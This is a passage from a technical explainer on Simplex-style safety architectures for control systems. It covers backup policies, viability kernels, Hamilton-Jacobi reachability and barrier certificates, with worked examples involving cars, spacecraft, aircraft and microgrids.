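The outcome would have been the same if the advanced controller had crashed, the planner had produced nonsense, or the module had run out of time halfway through its test. When a check fails or is late, the system misses an opportunity to do something better, but the old plan remains just as safe. The module only has to abandon the test by its deadline and send the stored command. In simulations with seven robots, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and a new command was due every 300 milliseconds. The same approach works with a fixed region. In *Safe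 Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) checks recoverability by simulating the backup policy and counts a simulation that runs out of time as a failure.

As with the miniature racing cars, a plan must be safe for its own length, but the safety theorem's long-term guarantee also depends on how the plan ends. Mehmood and colleagues' aircraft plans must end with the distance between every pair of aircraft growing. This is enough if the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, because the distance between two such aircraft keeps growing once it has started to grow. Their robot plans must end with courses that do not cross. This condition does not guarantee the required separation, because one robot can pass close behind another without crossing its future course.

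Unlike a policy, a list of commands also cannot react to disturbances. Suppose the system x' = x + u + w from the previous section, with u and w between −1 and 1, must keep x between −1 and 1. The policy u = −x keeps it there forever. With a fixed list of commands, the possible states after two steps fill an interval of length 4, but the allowed interval has length 2, so no list is permanently safe. Stored lists therefore suit systems that can end in a state where disturbances no longer accumulate, such as a car being parked.

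### When the module leaves the advanced controller alone

A module can satisfy the safety theorem trivially by rejecting every new plan and following the first one forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove a transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the module never interferes.

The theorem calls an action *recoverable* if some permanently safe plan begins with it. Because the planner has to commit itself before it sees the disturbance, this must be a single plan that works for all disturbances. The theorem then has three conditions:

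- The advanced controller proposes a recoverable action in every state that the system visits.
- The backup planner finds a permanently safe plan that begins with the proposed action whenever one exists.
- The module accepts every permanently safe plan.

Under these conditions the system carries out the advanced controller's action at every step. The proof follows the conditions in order: a suitable plan exists, the planner finds one, the module accepts it, and the plan's first command is the proposed action.

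Real systems rarely meet the last two conditions in full. Planners miss solutions, and a module that must allow for disturbances usually uses a set somewhat larger than the true set of possible states, so it rejects some safe plans. These shortcomings make the system more cautious, but the safety theorem still holds.

Simulations show how little Black-Box Simplex can interfere in practice. When four F-16s flew toward each other from the edge of a circle, the collision-avoidance neural networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. With Black-Box Simplex, the closest distance was 1,600 feet, just above the required 1,500, because it allowed more direct courses. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.

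### Returning control

Neither safety proof depends on what happened at earlier checks. Control can therefore return to the advanced controller as soon as one of its proposals passes, even immediately after a rejection. In a simulation of twelve robots crossing a circle, Mehmood and colleagues' module fell back on its stored plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets.

If control returns at the first opportunity and the advanced controller keeps pushing toward the boundary of R, the system switches back and forth, which Hsu and colleagues warn can make its motion erratic. Phan, Grosu and colleagues propose two stricter rules in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The module can simulate the advanced controller several steps ahead and return control only if it would not have to intervene again within those steps. Or it can wait until the state is a certain distance from the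 boundary at which it would intervene. The choice of rule does not affect safety, provided that the module never returns control for an action that would fail the one-step check. In their experiments, the exact number of steps or distance made little difference to the system's behavior.

SOTER uses a second, smaller region inside R, made up of states from which no sequence of actions could take the system out of R within 2Δ seconds. When the module returns control to the advanced controller in this region, that controller can therefore safely keep it for at least one period. Desai and colleagues explain that making the region smaller reduces switching but leaves the slower backup controller in charge for longer.

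If the advanced controller has not changed, it may well repeat the mistake that led to the switch. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain their neural network while the backup policy is in control. Using an inverted pendulum, they compared training on the backup policy's replacement action with training on the network's own rejected action, paired with a heavy penalty. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacement actions proposed at least one unrecoverable action in each of 1,000 test runs, apparently because seeing only corrected actions had not taught them what to avoid. The networks trained with the penalty proposed none in any run.

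### Whether the problem has only moved

One could object that the theorem is circular, because the invariance of R is already a statement about all future time. The infinite-time problem seems only to have moved from the advanced controller to the backup policy.

The problem of proving safety has moved to the backup policy, where it is much easier to solve because the designer can choose a policy simple enough to analyze. For the car, the proof of invariance took one line of algebra. No comparable proof exists for an arbitrary neural network, and the designer would need a new one after every update. The theorem holds for any action the advanced controller proposes, so the proof about the backup policy remains valid when engineers replace that controller or when it keeps learning during operation.

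Yang and colleagues divide the problem this way for a computational reason. Programs that calculate all the states a system can reach usually overestimate that set, and the overestimate tends to grow with the length of the prediction. The calculation works well over a single period, but over an unlimited horizon it often fails to converge. They therefore use such a program only for the one-step check. For the unlimited part, they look for a *barrier certificate*, a function that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative where the system starts, and never increases while the backup policy is in control. The function's value then stays at or below zero, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. They find candidates with numerical optimization and confirm them with an automated theorem prover, in case the optimizer has made an error.

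Moving the problem can also take it to conditions where the model is more reliable. A racing car is fastest at the limit of its tires' grip, where tire models are least accurate. Berrueta and colleagues prove invariance only for a recovery mode that steers the car back toward a reference path. Suppose this mode shrinks the distance to the path, suitably measured, at a rate of at least γ times that distance, and disturbances and model errors together increase it at a rate of at most D. If D ≤ γr, the distance cannot grow at the edge of a tube of radius r around the path, so the tube is robustly invariant. In their tests on a full-size autonomous racing car in the rain, the method repeatedly brought the car back from an aggressive racing line.

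The claim that the advanced controller needs no model holds for the part of the proof that covers what happens after the switch. Before the switch, the module must still verify that the car will be inside the tube at the end of the next interval, and the inequality it uses for this contains L, a bound on the car's behavior under the advanced controller. An accurate model is therefore needed for only one short interval instead of the whole future, but the car may already be at the limit of grip when that interval begins.

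Engineers also have to redo the proof about the backup policy if they change the brakes, load the car more heavily or add a new constraint.

### No promise of progress

The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe, but not that it completes its task. The car that ended up 4 millimeters from the wall met this guarantee, and a robot that never moves also meets it.

How much the system can do depends largely on the size of R. Bastani trained a neural network to move a cart to the right while balancing a pole on it, and compared two backup policies. The first could only hold the pole steady near its balance point, which made R so small that the cart stayed safe but could hardly move. The second could also bring a moving cart to rest. This enlarged R and let the cart travel farther, though not as far as the unsupervised network could take it. When runs lasted 1,000 steps instead of the 200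 used in training, the unsupervised network almost always failed to keep the pole within its limits, while both supervised versions remained safe throughout.

Some designs add a condition to make progress more likely. Desai and colleagues require the backup controller to bring the system, in finite time, to a state from which the module can return control. Their safety theorem does not use this condition, and meeting it does not ensure that the advanced controller will finish its task. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) points out that a Simplex system can alternate between its two controllers forever without reaching its goal. A proof that the vehicle arrives must therefore also show that the switching eventually ends. One of the paper's two designs for ensuring this uses a counter.

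## The viability kernel, the largest region that can be kept safe

A larger region R gives the advanced controller more freedom, so a designer wants the largest region that the safety theorem allows. Control theorists call this region the *viability kernel*.

### Some evolution or every evolution

The viability kernel is the largest control-invariant subset of the constraint set. It exists because the union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, as Rungger and Tabuada (2016) note in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*. Each state in the union belongs to one of the original sets, and some action keeps the next state in that same set. The kernel is therefore the union of all control-invariant subsets of the constraint set. It can be empty, in which case no policy can guarantee safety from any starting state.

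For a system with disturbances, the definition uses robustly control-invariant sets, and the argument about merging still holds. This robust version is also called the *discriminating kernel*, *infinite reachable set* or *maximal robust controlled invariant set*.

The term "viability" comes from the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. From 1976 on, he and his colleagues studied systems in biology and economics that can evolve in more than one way but must satisfy constraints such as scarcity. An evolution is viable if it never breaks the constraints. The viability kernel contains the states from which at least one viable evolution starts, while the smaller *invariance kernel* contains those from which every evolution is viable. Goebel, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Lyapunov-like Descriptions of Strong Forward Invariance for Differential Inclusions*, call the corresponding properties of a set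 weak and strong invariance. For example, the set {0} is weakly but not strongly invariant under dx/dt = √x, because a solution starting at 0 can either stay there or leave.

For the car with an untrusted controller, the invariance kernel is empty because the controller might hold the throttle open, while the viability kernel contains every state from which the car can still stop. With a decision module, the car can use the whole viability kernel.

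### Why no safe check accepts more

The safety theorem applies to the kernel, as it does to any other suitable region, when the backup policy always picks an action that leads back into the kernel.

A check against the kernel also never rejects an action that would be safe to accept. Suppose a proposed action may lead to a state y outside the kernel, and some policy could guarantee safety from y. Consider the set of all states, including y, that the system might visit from y under this policy, for any sequence of disturbances. These states all satisfy the constraints, and the policy keeps the system among them. The set is therefore robustly control invariant and must be part of the kernel. But it contains y, which is outside the kernel, so no such policy exists.

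In 1972 the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas proved that giving a policy a clock or a memory does not add any states from which it can guarantee safety, even though the policy can then act differently when it returns to the same state. If some policy, with or without memory, guarantees safety from a state, its first action must lead to a state from which the rest of the policy still guarantees safety. The set of all states from which safety can be guaranteed is therefore control invariant, and a fixed rule that looks only at the current state can keep the system in it.

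Rungger and Tabuada state the result in terms of permitted actions. For each state x in the kernel, let C(x) be the set of actions u for which f(x, u, w) is in the kernel for every w in W. Any policy that enforces the constraints forever must choose its action from C(x) at every step.

A violation is inevitable from every state outside the kernel if there are no disturbances, but if there are, the controller only loses the ability to rule one out. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, analyze a version with a fixed number of steps as a game in which the controller and "Nature" take turns, each knowing all the earlier moves. They work backward from the last step to find the states from which the controller can win. From any other state, some choice of disturbances leads to a violation whatever the controller does. A module that accepted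 actions leading to those other states might never cause an accident, but it would be relying on the disturbances to be mild.

### Finding the kernel by elimination

The 1972 work also describes a way to compute the kernel. It uses an operation R that takes a set of states Z and keeps only those from which some action holds the system in Z for one more step:

R(Z) = the states x in Z for which there is a u in U such that, for every w in W, f(x, u, w) is in Z

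(This R is an operation on sets, unlike the region R in the safety theorem.) If R(Z) = Z, the operation removes nothing, and Z is a *fixed point*. By definition, this is the same as Z being robustly control invariant, so the fixed points are the sets that a policy can keep the system inside. The kernel is the largest fixed point inside the constraint set.

One can find the kernel by starting with the constraint set and applying R repeatedly. After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which some policy can guarantee at least n more safe steps. No round removes a state in the kernel, because some action leads from that state back into the kernel, which earlier rounds have left intact. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is a fixed point that contains the kernel, and since the kernel is the largest fixed point, the two sets are equal.

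A coarse version of the car example can be worked out by hand. The gap to the wall is a whole number from 0 to 6 and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 3, which gives 28 states. At each step the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the gap then shrinks by the new speed. The gap must never fall below 0.

Round one removes the three states from which the car hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes. These are a gap of 0 with a speed of 2 or 3, and a gap of 1 with a speed of 3. In the last case, the car can slow to 2 but then needs 2 units of space and has only 1. Round two removes a gap of 2 with a speed of 3, because braking from there leads to a gap of 0 and a speed of 2, which breaks no constraint but was removed in round one. Round three removes nothing, so the remaining 24 states are the kernel.

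| | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 | Gap 5 | Gap 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed 3** | round 1 | round 1 | round 2 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| **Speed 2** | round 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| **Speed 1** | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| **Speed 0** | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |

Suppose the car has a speed of 3 and the advanced controller proposes to hold that speed. With a gap of 6, the module accepts the proposal because the next state, a gap of 3 at speed 3, is in the kernel. With a gap of 5, the module rejects it because the car would still have a gap of 2 after the step but could no longer avoid the wall.

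If a disturbance can shrink the gap by one extra unit at any step in which the car moves, the car needs a gap of at least 2 at a speed of 2 and at least 5 at a speed of 3, which leaves 21 states. If the disturbance can also move a stopped car, every state eventually fails. Each round removes more states, and none are left after seven rounds.

### Surviving any number of steps is not surviving forever

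On a finite grid, the elimination must end because every round except the last removes at least one state. With infinitely many states, it may never end, and the set of states that survive every round can be larger than the kernel. A state survives every round if, for every number n, some policy can guarantee n safe steps from it.

In one example, a state a has infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Action n leads into a chain of n states, which the system follows one state per step until it violates a constraint at the end. From a, the system can survive a thousand steps by taking action 1,000, and any other finite number in the same way, so no round of elimination removes a. But every action eventually leads to a violation, so the kernel is empty.

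The choice of action depends on n, but a policy that must stay safe forever has to choose one action now. Only a survives all the rounds, and applying R once more removes it, because none of its actions leads back to a.

In Bertsekas's own example, the state is a single number that must stay between −2 and 2, and the action can be any number in the same range. The states that survive n rounds are those no farther than 1 + 2⁻ⁿ from zero, except for exactly 1 and −1. A state that is 2⁻ⁿ beyond 1 therefore lasts exactly n more steps. As n grows, the outer strips shrink to nothing, leaving the states strictly between −1 and 1, which survive every round. But from those states the controller can only delay failure by landing closer to 1 or −1, and landing exactly on either is fatal. The kernel is therefore empty again, even though the elimination converges to a whole interval.

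In both examples, the actions that work for longer and longer do not converge to one that works forever. *Compactness* rules this out. A set of ordinary numbers or vectors is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The relevant set for each round n contains every pair of a state and an action that leads from it only to states that survived the previous rounds. Bertsekas proved that if these sets are compact from some n onward, the elimination converges to the kernel.

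The proof only has to consider a single state x that survives every round. For each n, the actions at x that are good for n steps form a nonempty compact set. These sets are nested, since an action that is good for n + 1 steps is also good for n, and nested, nonempty compact sets always have a point in common. An action in all of them leads only to states that also survive every round, so the surviving states form a control-invariant set. In the chain example, the actions good for n steps are n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on. These sets are nested and nonempty, but no number belongs to all of them.

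Most engineering models meet the condition. It holds if there are finitely many states and actions, as in any digital computation. It also holds if the constraint set and the action set are compact and the disturbance is added to a continuous function of the state and action. For switched systems, in which the controller selects an operating mode, *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) proves convergence whenever the constraint set is compact.

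Being safe for every finite number of steps can differ from being safe forever only when a controller can choose its inputs. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* treats linear systems with uncertain dynamics but no control input, such as a system under a fixed policy. If a state of such a system is safe for every finite number of steps, so are all its possible successors, because there is no choice of input that could depend on the number of steps. A state that is safe for every finite number of steps under a fixed backup policy is therefore safe forever under that policy.

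The computation can converge without ever finishing. Rungger and Tabuada explain that it generally does not finish for controllable linear systems without disturbances whose constraints have flat faces, which are one of the most popular classes of problem. Stopping early is dangerous because the remaining set is too large. After round one on the grid, the set still contains the state with a gap of 2 and a speed of 3. A module that relied on this set would let the car enter that state, and the car would then hit the wall.

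Rungger and Tabuada address this by tolerating a small violation of the constraints. For a controllable linear system with compact constraints, the designer picks a tolerance δ, as small as desired, and the computation stops after finitely many rounds. Either no states remain, which proves that no policy can enforce the constraints, or the computation yields a robustly control-invariant set that breaks the limits on states and actions by at most δ. They also give a conservative method that finds a set inside the kernel.

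### A kernel in closed form

For very simple systems, a formula can replace the elimination. Hobbs and colleagues give one for the spacecraft with position x₁, velocity x₂ and an acceleration u between −1 and 1, when the only constraint is that it must not hit an obstacle at 0. The constraint set is x₁ ≤ 0, and the kernel is the set where h ≥ 0, with

h = −2x₁ − x₂² if x₂ > 0

h = −x₁ if x₂ ≤ 0

A spacecraft that is moving away from the obstacle or standing still is safe wherever it is. One that approaches at speed x₂ needs a distance of x₂²/2 to stop under full reverse thrust, so at position x₁ its speed must not exceed √(−2x₁).

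The rate of change of h shows why this set is the kernel. While the spacecraft is approaching,

dh/dt = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u)

Since u cannot be less than −1, this rate is never positive. Full reverse thrust makes it zero, so a spacecraft with h ≥ 0 can hold h constant until it stops. At the boundary of the kernel, where h = 0, full reverse thrust is the only action that keeps the spacecraft inside.

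If h is negative, no action can increase it. Suppose h starts at −0.01. Then x₂² is at least 0.01 − 2x₁ throughout the approach, so the spacecraft's speed never falls below 0.1 before it reaches the obstacle. It must therefore collide in finite time.

The same reasoning gives the kernel for the box from the earlier example, in which x₁ and x₂ both had to stay between −1 and 1. A spacecraft moving right must satisfy x₁ + x₂²/2 ≤ 1, and the mirror image of this condition applies when it moves left. The two conditions cut curved pieces off two opposite corners of the box, reducing the area from 4 to 3.67. The ellipse V ≤ 1, which the earlier example proved invariant, has an area of 2.74, so it covers about three quarters of the kernel. The kernel also includes states that the ellipse leaves out, such as the spacecraft at rest at x₁ = 0.95.

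### The cost of exact computation

Few systems have such a formula. The general method for the rest is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, which assigns each state a number instead of only keeping or removing it. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin at state x, such as the gap to the wall. It is negative exactly when x violates a constraint. The *value* V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from x onward, if the controller keeps that minimum as large as possible under worst-case disturbances. Where the compactness condition holds, the kernel is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0.

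For a system that moves in steps, the computation starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly replaces V(x) by

the smaller of ℓ(x) and max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w))

Each round does what R does, but also records how safe or unsafe each state is. On the grid, a car with a gap of 6 and a speed of 3 ends up with a value of 3, the gap it would have left after braking to a stop. A car with a gap of 2 at the same speed has a value of −1, because its gap is one unit shorter than its stopping distance.

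In continuous time, the final value satisfies a partial differential equation combined with an inequality:

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of min over w of ∇V(x) · F(x, u, w) } = 0

At each state, neither term is negative and at least one is zero. If the first term is zero, the margin is already at its lowest. If the second is zero, the lowest margin is still to come, and V stays constant while both sides play their best actions. For the approaching spacecraft, ℓ = −x₁ and V = −x₁ − x₂²/2, the distance left after a full-thrust stop. Then ∇V · F = −x₂(1 + u), which reaches its maximum of 0 at u = −1.

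This product is a linear function of u, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* explains that the same is true whenever the action enters the dynamics linearly. The policy that achieves the value is then *bang-bang*, meaning it always uses the actuators at full strength in one direction or the other, as in an emergency stop.

A computer usually solves the equation on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 40 points per variable and 4 bytes per point, a system with two variables needs 6 kilobytes, one with six needs 16 gigabytes, and one with seven needs 655 gigabytes. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation take twelve variables, which would need 67 million terabytes. The computer also has to update every grid point in each round. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*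 puts the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables.

Even a grid small enough to compute with does not give the exact kernel of the original system, because most next states fall between grid points. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that the usual algorithms guarantee the right answer only in the limit of infinitely fine grids, so at any finite resolution they may classify unsafe states as safe. The paper's method avoids this error at any resolution by overestimating the set of states from which failure is possible.

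On the car's grid, a larger gap is never worse, so the kernel can be stored as the smallest safe gap for each speed. The four numbers 0, 0, 1 and 3 hold the same information as the table of 28 entries. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this idea for systems whose dynamics preserve such an ordering, and proves that its thresholds define exactly the same set as a search through the states. Storing thresholds removes one variable from the table, but the table still grows exponentially with the number of remaining variables.

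For linear systems, inequalities can describe the sets without a grid. Rungger and Tabuada note that the amount of computation may then grow exponentially with the number of rounds instead.

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the table with a neural network trained to represent V. As *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes, the training penalizes violations of the equation at sampled states and times, so the method doesn't need to store a grid. DeepReach uses a fixed time horizon, so even a perfect solution rules out failures only up to that horizon. The resulting set shrinks toward the kernel as the horizon grows.

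According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states as systems become more complex, and it has particular trouble with systems that have many variables and complicated dynamics and constraints.

Newer methods can handle much larger problems. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) learned accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. They also trained a safety filter for a small racing car. The filter takes as input more than 16,000 numbers describing the car's surroundings. It worked on tracks that were not used in training, and it avoided collisions in real time on a physical radio-controlled car.

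These results do not make the learned set a valid region for the safety theorem. Even a small average error can put some unsafe states on the safe side of V = 0, and one such state is enough to break the induction. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* reports two case studies in which filters based on learned values kept every run safe, but adds that using an approximate value does not automatically preserve the guarantee. *ConDR* (2026) tries to keep the error on the conservative side by training the network toward a function that lies below the true value, so that the predicted unsafe set contains the real one with a margin. This reduced collisions when the network served as a safety filter, and the margin can also absorb a limited mismatch between the model and the real system.

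### From the backup set to the constraint set

Because the kernel is so expensive to compute, most decision modules check against a smaller set, the recoverable region of a particular backup policy. The sets involved are nested:

backup set ⊆ recoverable region ⊆ viability kernel ⊆ constraint set

The backup set lies in the recoverable region because a system that starts in the backup set has already reached it. The recoverable region is forward invariant under the backup policy and lies inside the constraint set, so it is one of the sets we merged to form the kernel.

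When the car is moving at 20 m/s without disturbances, the gentler backup policy brakes at 4 m/s² and its recoverable region begins 50 meters from the wall, while the kernel begins at 40 meters. At 45 meters the car can still stop, but not with this backup policy, so the module rejects every action that would take the car there at that speed. If the backup policy brakes at the full 5 m/s² instead, its recoverable region is the whole kernel, and no other safe module could accept an action that this one rejects.

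## How a backup policy enlarges a small safe set

A small backup set can protect a much larger region, because the system only has to be able to reach the set safely from wherever the backup policy takes over. The car's backup set contains only parked cars, but it protects every moving car that still has room to stop.

### The recoverable region

Let B be the backup set, C the constraint set and π the backup policy. We leave out disturbances for now. Write φ(k, x) for the state that the system reaches from x after k steps of π. For a backup horizon of T steps, the recoverable region R(T) contains every state x that meets two conditions:

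φ(k, x) is in C for k = 0, 1, ..., T

φ(T, x) is in B

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use the same definition in continuous time.

R(T) lies inside C because the first condition includes k = 0. To show that R(T) is also forward invariant under π, take any x in R(T) and let y = φ(1, x) be the next state. Over T steps, the trajectory from y consists of the states φ(1, x), …, φ(T + 1, x). All but the last are in C because x is in R(T). Since φ(T, x) is in B and the policy never leaves B, φ(T + 1, x) is also in B, and therefore in C. So y meets both conditions and belongs to R(T).

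R(T) is therefore a valid region for the safety theorem. The decision module doesn't have to compute or store it. For each proposed action, the module simulates one step of that action and then T steps of the backup policy, and tests whether the path stays in C and ends in B. A finite simulation is enough to answer a question about all future time, because the proof that the policy never leaves B covers everything after the simulation ends. For the car at 20 m/s, the simulated stop lasts 40 steps, or 4 seconds. (Model predictive control, which makes a new plan of fixed length at every check, often relies on the same idea by requiring each plan to end in an invariant "terminal set".)

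As with R in the safety theorem, π itself has to keep the system in B. Suppose B contains the states from which an aircraft could circle safely, but the backup policy flies straight through that area and out the other side. An aircraft that would be in the area exactly T steps after one check may have left it T steps after the next. The designer can fix this by having a second policy take over on arrival and accepting any arrival within T steps. Chen and colleagues combine two policies this way in their proof, then assume for simplicity that one policy does both jobs.

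A longer horizon never makes the region smaller, because a path that is in B after T steps is still there one step later. A short horizon can be very restrictive. If the car's module simulates only 2 seconds of braking, it can't confirm a stop from any speed above 10 m/s, so it will hold the car to about that speed even when the wall is kilometers away.

Once the horizon covers the longest stop, extending it no longer enlarges the recoverable region, whose size then depends on the backup policy. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of a car that must stay within 1.8 meters of its lane's center and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. They compared the recoverable region with a close approximation of the viability kernel from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The region was clearly smaller than the kernel when the policy steered toward the center while holding a set speed, but almost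 identical to it when the policy braked to a stop and steered harder.

### Work in advance and work at run time

A recoverable region is itself invariant, so it can serve as a new backup set. Chen and colleagues prove that using R(T₁) as the backup set with a horizon of T₂ gives exactly R(T₁ + T₂). The designer can therefore choose how much of the backup path to settle in advance and how much to leave to the module.

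For the car, the designer could work out in advance that every state with a speed of at most 10 m/s and a gap of at least v²/10 is safe under full braking. With this larger backup set, the module needs to simulate only 2 seconds of braking from 20 m/s. After those 2 seconds, a car that started 40 meters from the wall is moving at 10 m/s with 10 meters left, which is just inside the set.

Simulating the shorter path takes less computation and accumulates less model error. Halving the simulated time cuts the error from an unmodeled acceleration of 0.2 m/s² from 1.6 meters to 0.4. The proof about the larger set must still account for such an acceleration during the rest of the stop, but that computation can run offline for hours.

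At the other extreme, the designer prepares almost nothing. In the lane-keeping test, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability took 37 seconds in advance and then 0.5 milliseconds per decision. The backup method needed no set computation in advance but took 5 milliseconds per decision, mostly to choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one (described in "Rules for accepting actions and how often they intervene"). For a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, computing an explicit set was infeasible, while the backup method took 33 milliseconds per decision.

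### Ellipsoids from linear matrix inequalities

The oldest way to compute a backup set for Simplex starts from a linear model, x' = Ax + Gu, where A and G are matrices. The backup policy is u = −Kx, and the set is an ellipsoid on which V(x) = xᵀPx is at most 1. The matrix P holds the coefficients of V, which is a quadratic function like the one for the spacecraft. The policy keeps the system in the ellipsoid if V shrinks by at least a fraction α at every step, which is the condition

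(A − GK)ᵀP(A − GK) ≤ (1 − α)P

For matrices, this inequality means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. The ellipsoid must also fit inside the constraint set. If each constraint has the form aᵀx ≤ b, this requires

√(aᵀP⁻¹a) ≤ b

The left side is how far the ellipsoid extends in the direction of a. For the spacecraft and the limit x₁ ≤ 1, it equals 0.916, the same value we found by completing the square.

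To find the largest ellipsoid that meets both conditions, the designer can search for P and K together. This search is hard because P and K multiply each other in the first condition. Rewriting that condition in terms of P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹ turns it into a *linear matrix inequality*, which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to have no negative eigenvalues. Problems of this kind are convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Danbing Seto, Enrique Ferreira and Theodore Marz used this method in 2000 to develop a baseline controller for landing an F-16 automatically.

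Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, add a deadline for returning to a smaller region where the advanced controller normally works. If r is the distance from the target state to the nearest edge of that region, and D is the distance to the farthest point of the constraint set, they require

α ≥ 1 − (r/D)^(2/n)

for a return within n steps. With r/D = 0.1 and n = 20, V has to shrink by about 21 percent per step. The formula treats the distance from the target as proportional to √V, which is exact only when the ellipsoid is a sphere. If the ellipsoid is elongated, the system may miss the deadline, although it still never leaves the ellipsoid.

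These proofs apply to the linear model. Adhikary and Dey's optimization also does not limit u, so the designer must check separately that the actuators can deliver −Kx everywhere in the set, as we did for the spacecraft's thrusters.

### Switching conditions from barrier certificates

An ellipsoid often fits badly inside the true recoverable region. A barrier certificate can describe other shapes, and *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) shows how to derive the module's test from one. The backup policy keeps the system in the region where their certificate h is positive. Unsafe states have negative h, the opposite of Yang and colleagues' sign convention.

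One of their two methods for finding h starts with an ellipsoid and expands it by *sum-of-squares optimization*. A sum of squared polynomials is never negative, and a solver can search for such sums efficiently, so the designer writes each condition on h as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. The other method trains a neural network to represent h and then uses an optimizer to check the conditions exactly.

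The module needs to know whether h will still be positive after one control period of length η. It predicts this with a Taylor expansion and hands control to the backup policy if

h + η·dh/dt + ½η²·d²h/dt² + ... − λ ≤ 0

where the derivatives assume the proposed action, and λ is a bound on the terms that the expansion leaves out.

For the spacecraft approaching an obstacle, h = −2x₁ − x₂² and dh/dt = −2x₂(1 + u). At x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0.9, h is 0.19. If the advanced controller proposes coasting for 0.1 s, h will fall by 0.18 to 0.01, so the module accepts. If it proposes full forward thrust for the same time, the first two terms of the Taylor expansion of h already give −0.17, so the module refuses.

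The bound λ is valid only while the state stays within stated limits, such as a range of voltages and currents. The module therefore also switches whenever the state could cross one of these limits within one period.

The formula bounds h only at the end of the period. The published proof applies the bound to the whole period, but h could drop below zero and recover before the period ends. Using the polynomial's lowest value over the period would fix this. The calculation of λ also relies on a numerical optimizer that can stop at a local maximum and return too small a bound.

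Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where the voltage of the solar inverter had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts. In 100 runs from random starting states, a faulty controller kept raising the voltage. The module switched after 127.4 steps on average, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The test therefore shortened the advanced controller's time by only about three steps, or 9 milliseconds. When a well-trained neural network controlled the inverter instead, the module never intervened in 100 runs of each of three configurations.

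### Reachability while the system runs

A single simulated path does not account for measurement errors or the simulator's rounding. Reachability programs can, because they calculate every state the system could reach, but for a long time they were too slow to run between two control commands.

*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) made such a program fast enough for small embedded processors. It followed a 2014 conference paper of the same name by Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha. Earlier designs computed the switching rule entirely in advance, either by optimization or by offline reachability. The new design combined elements of both with a reachability computation at run time. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, it more than doubled the size of the verified region compared with the earlier approach. The program ran on ARM processors and AVR microcontrollers,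 the first demonstration of this kind of computation on embedded hardware.

The module in such a design may repeat the same proof each time the system returns to the same place. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that keeps the results instead. It starts with a modest region verified offline. When the advanced controller proposes an action that would leave this region, the module tries to prove that the new states are safe too. It enlarges the predicted states into a small box and follows the backup policy from there, one period at a time. If the resulting sets avoid all unsafe states and end up inside the known region, or inside sets reached earlier in the calculation, the module adds them to the region. If it can't finish the proof within a fixed number of steps, the region stays the same.

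The module can also repair the backup policy. In one example, a number x must stay between −3 and 8, and the offline proof covers the region from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller proposes moving to 4, the module proves that the backup policy would bring x back down, so the region grows to 4. From 6, however, the backup policy would let x keep rising past 8. The module searches for a short list of commands that leads back into the region and finds that two "down" commands are enough. It adds them to the policy, and the region grows to 6. A further repair extends it to 8.

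Both steps keep the region invariant because every new state leads to another new state or to an old one. Unlike most methods, this one can also enforce requirements with deadlines. In a model of two connected water tanks, the second tank had to refill to 0.3 meters within 30 time units whenever its level fell below 0.12. The proof covers this deadline by including a clock in the state.

On models of two Formula One tracks, the first lap required many proofs, but later laps required fewer, and the number settled at about 40 per lap. The initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each proof took less than a second, and a test without a new proof took about 10 milliseconds. If a proof isn't ready in time, the backup policy takes over and the result is available on the next lap. Over 7.5 laps, making the box four times as wide cut the number of proofs from 2,945 to 803 but raised the number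 of interventions from 123 to 268, because proofs about larger boxes fail more often. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on one track and 18 on the other, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making repairs in a simulator beforehand. The proofs hold for a simplified car that can change speed instantly and face only 36 directions.

### Enlarging the backup set itself

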